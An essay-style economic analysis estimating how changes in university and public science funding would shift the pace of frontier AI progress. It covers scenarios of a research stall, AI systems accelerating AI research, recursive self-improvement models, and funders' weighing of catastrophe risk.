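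| Software's share of progress | 30% | 5 | 80% | 14 |
| Universities' share of software progress | 5% | 2 | 41% | 19 |
| Elasticity | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 17 |
| All three at once | – | 0.3 | – | 60 |

The high value for universities includes papers they wrote with companies. The low value reflects that two papers from Google and DeepMind account for most of the known compute savings from new methods. Even with every input at its high value, the gain is two months in five years.

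These figures assume that new money helps immediately, which it cannot. If researchers need two years to do the work and companies need another year to adopt it, the money helps only in the last two of the five years, and the gain falls to three and a half days. With a lag of five years or more, there is no gain within the period.

The effect also shrinks if companies would soon have made the same discoveries. Suppose they would have found every university method one year later. The extra research then puts AI ahead by at most one year's worth of additional methods, because companies would already have found the older ones themselves. The lead levels off at less than two days, however long the funding lasts.

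For larger changes in funding, e becomes an exponent. Halving the funding multiplies university output by 0.5^0.5, or 0.71, and sets AI back by 51 days over five years. Doubling it brings AI forward by 72 days. No economist has estimated an elasticity from changes this large in AI research, so these two results are rougher than the nine-day estimate.

The calculation counts only published methods, but public money also trains researchers. In the worst case considered earlier, a 20 percent cut in doctoral places leaves companies 5 percent short of research staff by 2034. If the speed of software progress is proportional to research labour raised to the power 0.55, as Tadepalli assumes, this shortage slows software progress by 2.8 percent and overall AI progress by 1.4 percent, or about five days for every year it lasts. A 20 percent cut in university research would delay progress by about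 four days a year through lost methods. The effects are similar in size, but the shortage of researchers arrives later and takes longer to repair.

### If current methods stop improving

All of this assumes that AI keeps advancing roughly as it does now. Several researchers who helped build the field doubt that it will. If progress stalled, a new idea would be far more valuable than another refinement of current methods.

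Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 to co-found Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that an age of scaling was giving way to a new age of research. His main reason was that current models generalise much worse than people do. Richard Sutton had made a more basic objection on the same podcast two months earlier. Sutton thinks an intelligent system must have goals and learn continually from the results of its own actions, whereas language models learn to imitate what people write.

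Yann LeCun has long argued that language models will not reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the physical world. He left Meta around the end of 2025 to found a company that works on world models. Llion Jones, one of the Transformer's inventors and a co-founder of the Tokyo company Sakana AI, told a conference in October 2025 that he was sick of transformers. He complained that money and competition had led researchers to all refine the same design instead of looking for its replacement.

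None of these arguments is about public funding. Sutskever, LeCun and Jones all went on to found private companies, where investors pay for their work, so an idea can come from outside the largest laboratories without coming from public science.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI progress is speeding up rather than stalling. Epoch AI found that progress has accelerated since 2023 on three of four capability measures, and that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as other models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the length of software tasks models can complete has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months before. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could do tasks that take people about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks that take them 12 hours.

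The sceptics can reply that these tests mostly use tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers. A model could keep improving on them and still be poor at learning from experience, which is what Sutton thinks matters. Fast growth also doesn't rule out a later slowdown. Anthropic describes a scenario in which more compute and data cannot produce the judgement of a great researcher, so progress would need a replacement for the Transformer. The company considers this unlikely because none of its measurements has begun to level off.

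Reasoning training complicates both positions. Its success suggests that the field needed something besides larger pre-training runs, as Sutskever says. But OpenAI developed it, and progress sped up, so the need for new ideas is not by itself a reason to expect them from universities.

The value of public science as insurance against a stall depends on the chance that progress needs a new idea (p), the chance that public science supplies it first (q), and the time companies would otherwise take to find it (D):

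expected gain = p × q × D

If the elasticity is 0.5, a 10 percent rise in funding raises q by 5 percent, for example from 30 percent to 31.5 percent. The table shows three sets of assumptions.

| View | p | q | D | Gain from all public science | Gain from 10% more funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stall is unlikely and companies would escape it | 5% | 10% | 1 year | 2 days | 2 hours |
| Middle | 20% | 30% | 3 years | 66 days | 3 days |
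| A stall is likely and companies are looking in the wrong place | 60% | 60% | 10 years | 3.6 years | 66 days |

On the middle assumptions, the insurance adds only three days to the nine. If the sceptics are entirely right, public science would matter a great deal, and even a modest increase in funding would bring AI forward by about two months.

Of four major changes in language models since 2014 (attention, the Transformer, the corrected scaling law and reasoning training), only attention came from a university. By that record, a value of 30 percent for q is generous to universities unless companies have become worse at exploring, as Jones believes. Extra funding raises q only if it reaches approaches that companies neglect.

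### AI systems that do AI research

AI companies increasingly use their own models to develop the next ones. A company that can run thousands of software agents needs outside researchers less, and it can keep the agents' discoveries to itself.

Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's main codebase, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company concedes that the eightfold increase overstates the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 research employees in March, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI, and Anthropic suspects that this was also too high.

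Kwa, a researcher at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, used standard economic models to estimate how eight times as much code would affect researchers' total output. If the new code is as good as the old, that output should have more than doubled (Kwa, 2026). Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

Experiments show more clearly which parts of research the models can do. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The starting program had plenty of room for improvement, so real training runs are unlikely to speed up by nearly as much.

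In another test, agents worked on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over well to full-size models.

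Models are still weaker at judging what to try next. Anthropic asked models to suggest the next step at 129 points where a researcher had gone down a wrong path. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's 64 percent of the time. At 127 other points, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. Because the first set consists of people's mistakes, the 64 percent figure is weak evidence about who has better judgement overall.

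Most of this evidence comes from a company describing its own products. The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to examine its data and interview its staff, and that METR takes no payment for such work.

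Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's own capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gives 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier progress was faster than its index suggested.

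METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speedup. But Bot Mutiny also reports METR's view that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

Readers cannot check much of this. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. If that is right, Anthropic has methods worth copying, and neither its rivals nor universities will learn them from the report.

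If total progress becomes twice as fast while universities contribute as much as before, their share of progress halves, and 10 percent more funding brings AI forward by about four days instead of the estimated nine. The gain is seven days if progress is 1.3 times as fast, which is METR's lower figure, and three days if it is 3 times as fast, its upper figure. The lag also matters more. At double the pace, a project that takes three years to reach companies would arrive after what used to be six years of progress, and some of its results would be obsolete.

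However, AI agents can build on published ideas as well as secret ones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model this process as a loop. Better methods make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better methods. Progress keeps accelerating without more researchers or chips if

a + (b × c) > 1

The first term, a, is the effect of past discoveries on the rate of new ones. The second term is b, the effect of AI's capability on that rate, multiplied by c, the effect of better methods on capability. All three are elasticities. In most industries a is well below 1, because ideas become harder to find. An AI that could do all of a researcher's work would therefore not guarantee continuing acceleration.

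With the data now available, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by 15 percent. Their rough estimate of the actual effect since coding agents appeared is 9 percent, and rising. The loop then has about 60 percent of the strength it needs. A university discovery would lead AI to further discoveries worth 0.6 as much, those would lead to others worth 0.36, and so on:

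1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5

If the loop kept that strength, an outside idea would eventually contribute 2.5 times as much as it would without the loop. This could cancel much or all of the fall from nine days to four. That depends on how useful university ideas are to the companies' agents, which nobody outside the companies can measure.

Others expect the loop to pass the threshold soon. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when AI has plausibly caused the pace of progress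 to double. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already met it. If they are right, most science grants awarded in 2027 will produce results too late to influence the period that matters most.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe how an acceleration could run out. AI may be much better at work that takes few resources to check, such as making code run faster, than at work that takes many, such as designing a new network. Suppose a training run has two parts that each use 1 unit of compute, and AI reduces only the second part, to a tenth of a unit. The total falls from 2 units to 1.1. After that, even unlimited progress on the second part can save only another 0.1 units.

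University research could then become more valuable. An idea that cuts the cost of the first part by a tenth would have saved 5 percent of the original total, but would save 9 percent of the new, smaller total. If agents quickly exhaust the easy improvements and leave the hard ones, those who expect AI to take over research and those who expect a stall may both be partly right.

Growing revenue also strengthens the companies' position. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. More revenue pays for more compute to train models and run research agents. University researchers can rent the same public models but have no comparable source of money to run them.

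### What the policy arguments assume

Wallsten and CSIS oppose science cuts on the ground that they would make a country lose its lead in AI. This argument requires public research to have a sizeable effect at the margin, and that effect to stay largely within the country. American universities alone supplied four of the 36 methods in Barnett's catalogue, or 11 percent. The White House proposed a 42 percent cut to the National Science Foundation's AI research in 2026. If all American public funding for university AI research fell by that much, frontier AI would be about 24 days behind where it would otherwise be after five years, assuming no lag and middle values for the other inputs.

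Most of that delay would not affect America's lead, because companies everywhere can read American papers. Countries cannot share trained people in the same way, so advocates would have a stronger case if they based it on doctoral places and visas rather than on discoveries.

The opposite argument is that cuts to public science would matter little because frontier research has moved into companies. This requires u or e to be close to zero, or companies to quickly replace whatever universities stop producing. Anthropic lends this view some support by arguing that large-scale research progress depends mostly on tools and resources, and that ideas like the Transformer arrive years apart. The argument is convincing for work on making current models cheaper or faster over the next few years, but much less so for the 2030s, because it depends on a supply of trained researchers that public money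 helps to pay for. It also depends on companies searching in the right places.

Both arguments assume faster AI progress is desirable, but some science funders are not sure it is. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), Matt Clancy of Open Philanthropy asks whether faster science in general is still worthwhile if it also brings dangerous technologies sooner. Clancy's example is biology. Science raises incomes and improves health, but it may also let more people create a deadly pandemic.

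Clancy based the estimate of that danger on a forecasting tournament in which specialists and skilled general forecasters disagreed widely. The expected returns to science are strongly positive if one leaves out the small chance that an engineered pandemic ends civilisation, but once that chance is included, the result depends on whose forecasts one believes and how much weight one gives the distant future. Depending on the assumptions, a dollar of science funding does 50 to 330 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

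The same reasoning can apply to AI, but science funding contributes to the danger differently. In Clancy's model, science itself creates the dangerous capability. In frontier AI, companies would create most of it anyway, and public science slightly changes when it arrives. A funder can use the nine days to estimate the added risk. Suppose that each year of delay would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point, because people would have longer to prepare. AI arriving nine days sooner would then raise the chance by about 0.025 percentage points, or one in 4,000. Whether the benefits of 10 percent more AI research justify that risk depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. Someone who thinks human extinction is possible could find the risk unacceptable even though the effect on timing is small.

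Berger and Reid (2025) make Open Philanthropy's public case for speeding up science in *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance And Growth Fund*. They argue from economic growth and do not discuss AI. They cite an estimate by Ben Jones and Larry Summers that each dollar of R&D returns $14.40 to society, and they say paperwork, slow reviews and a preference for safe projects hold research back. The fund therefore supports reform more than research. One grantee, the Institute for Progress, has worked with the National Science Foundation on new ways to fund risky projects.

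In 2025 Open Philanthropy valued ordinary science funding at about 70 times a cash gift to someone earning $50,000, but it wanted its grants to reach about 2,100 times, so each dollar spent on reform of this kind must do as much good as $30 of research grants. If the entire fund went to science policy and met that standard, its $40 million a year would be equivalent to $1.2 billion of research, or 0.6 percent of federal R&D. If the benefit were spread evenly over all fields, it would bring frontier AI forward by about eight hours over five years. Open Philanthropy could reasonably leave such a small effect out of its argument, unless its reforms helped AI research much more than other fields.

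### General science and grants aimed at AI

People who hold these positions often treat "science funding" as one thing, but AI made up only about 2 percent of US federal R&D in fiscal 2025. The table compares two ways for the government to spend an extra $10 billion a year, either evenly across all fields or entirely on AI. It uses the American universities' 11 percent share of methods and assumes an elasticity of 0.5 and no lag.

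| Use of an extra $10 billion a year | Rise in federal AI funding | AI brought forward over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all federal R&D | 5% | 2 to 3 days |
| All spent on AI research | 239% | 85 days |

The second figure is much less reliable, because universities could not hire enough good researchers to use three times as much money well, at least in the first few years. Even so, the two policies clearly differ. Extra money for general science goes mainly to medicine, physics, defense and space, and most of its benefits have nothing to do with AI. A funder who wants those benefits without faster AI could exclude research on AI capabilities and still support nearly everything else.

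The table leaves out the slower effects that general science has on AI through chips and trained people. A funder cannot avoid these effects by choosing grants carefully, because nobody knows which physics students will later work on AI.

Excluding research on AI capabilities is hard because a better understanding of how a network works can also show developers how to improve it. National computing centers could speed up work on either safety or capability, depending on who receives the computing time.
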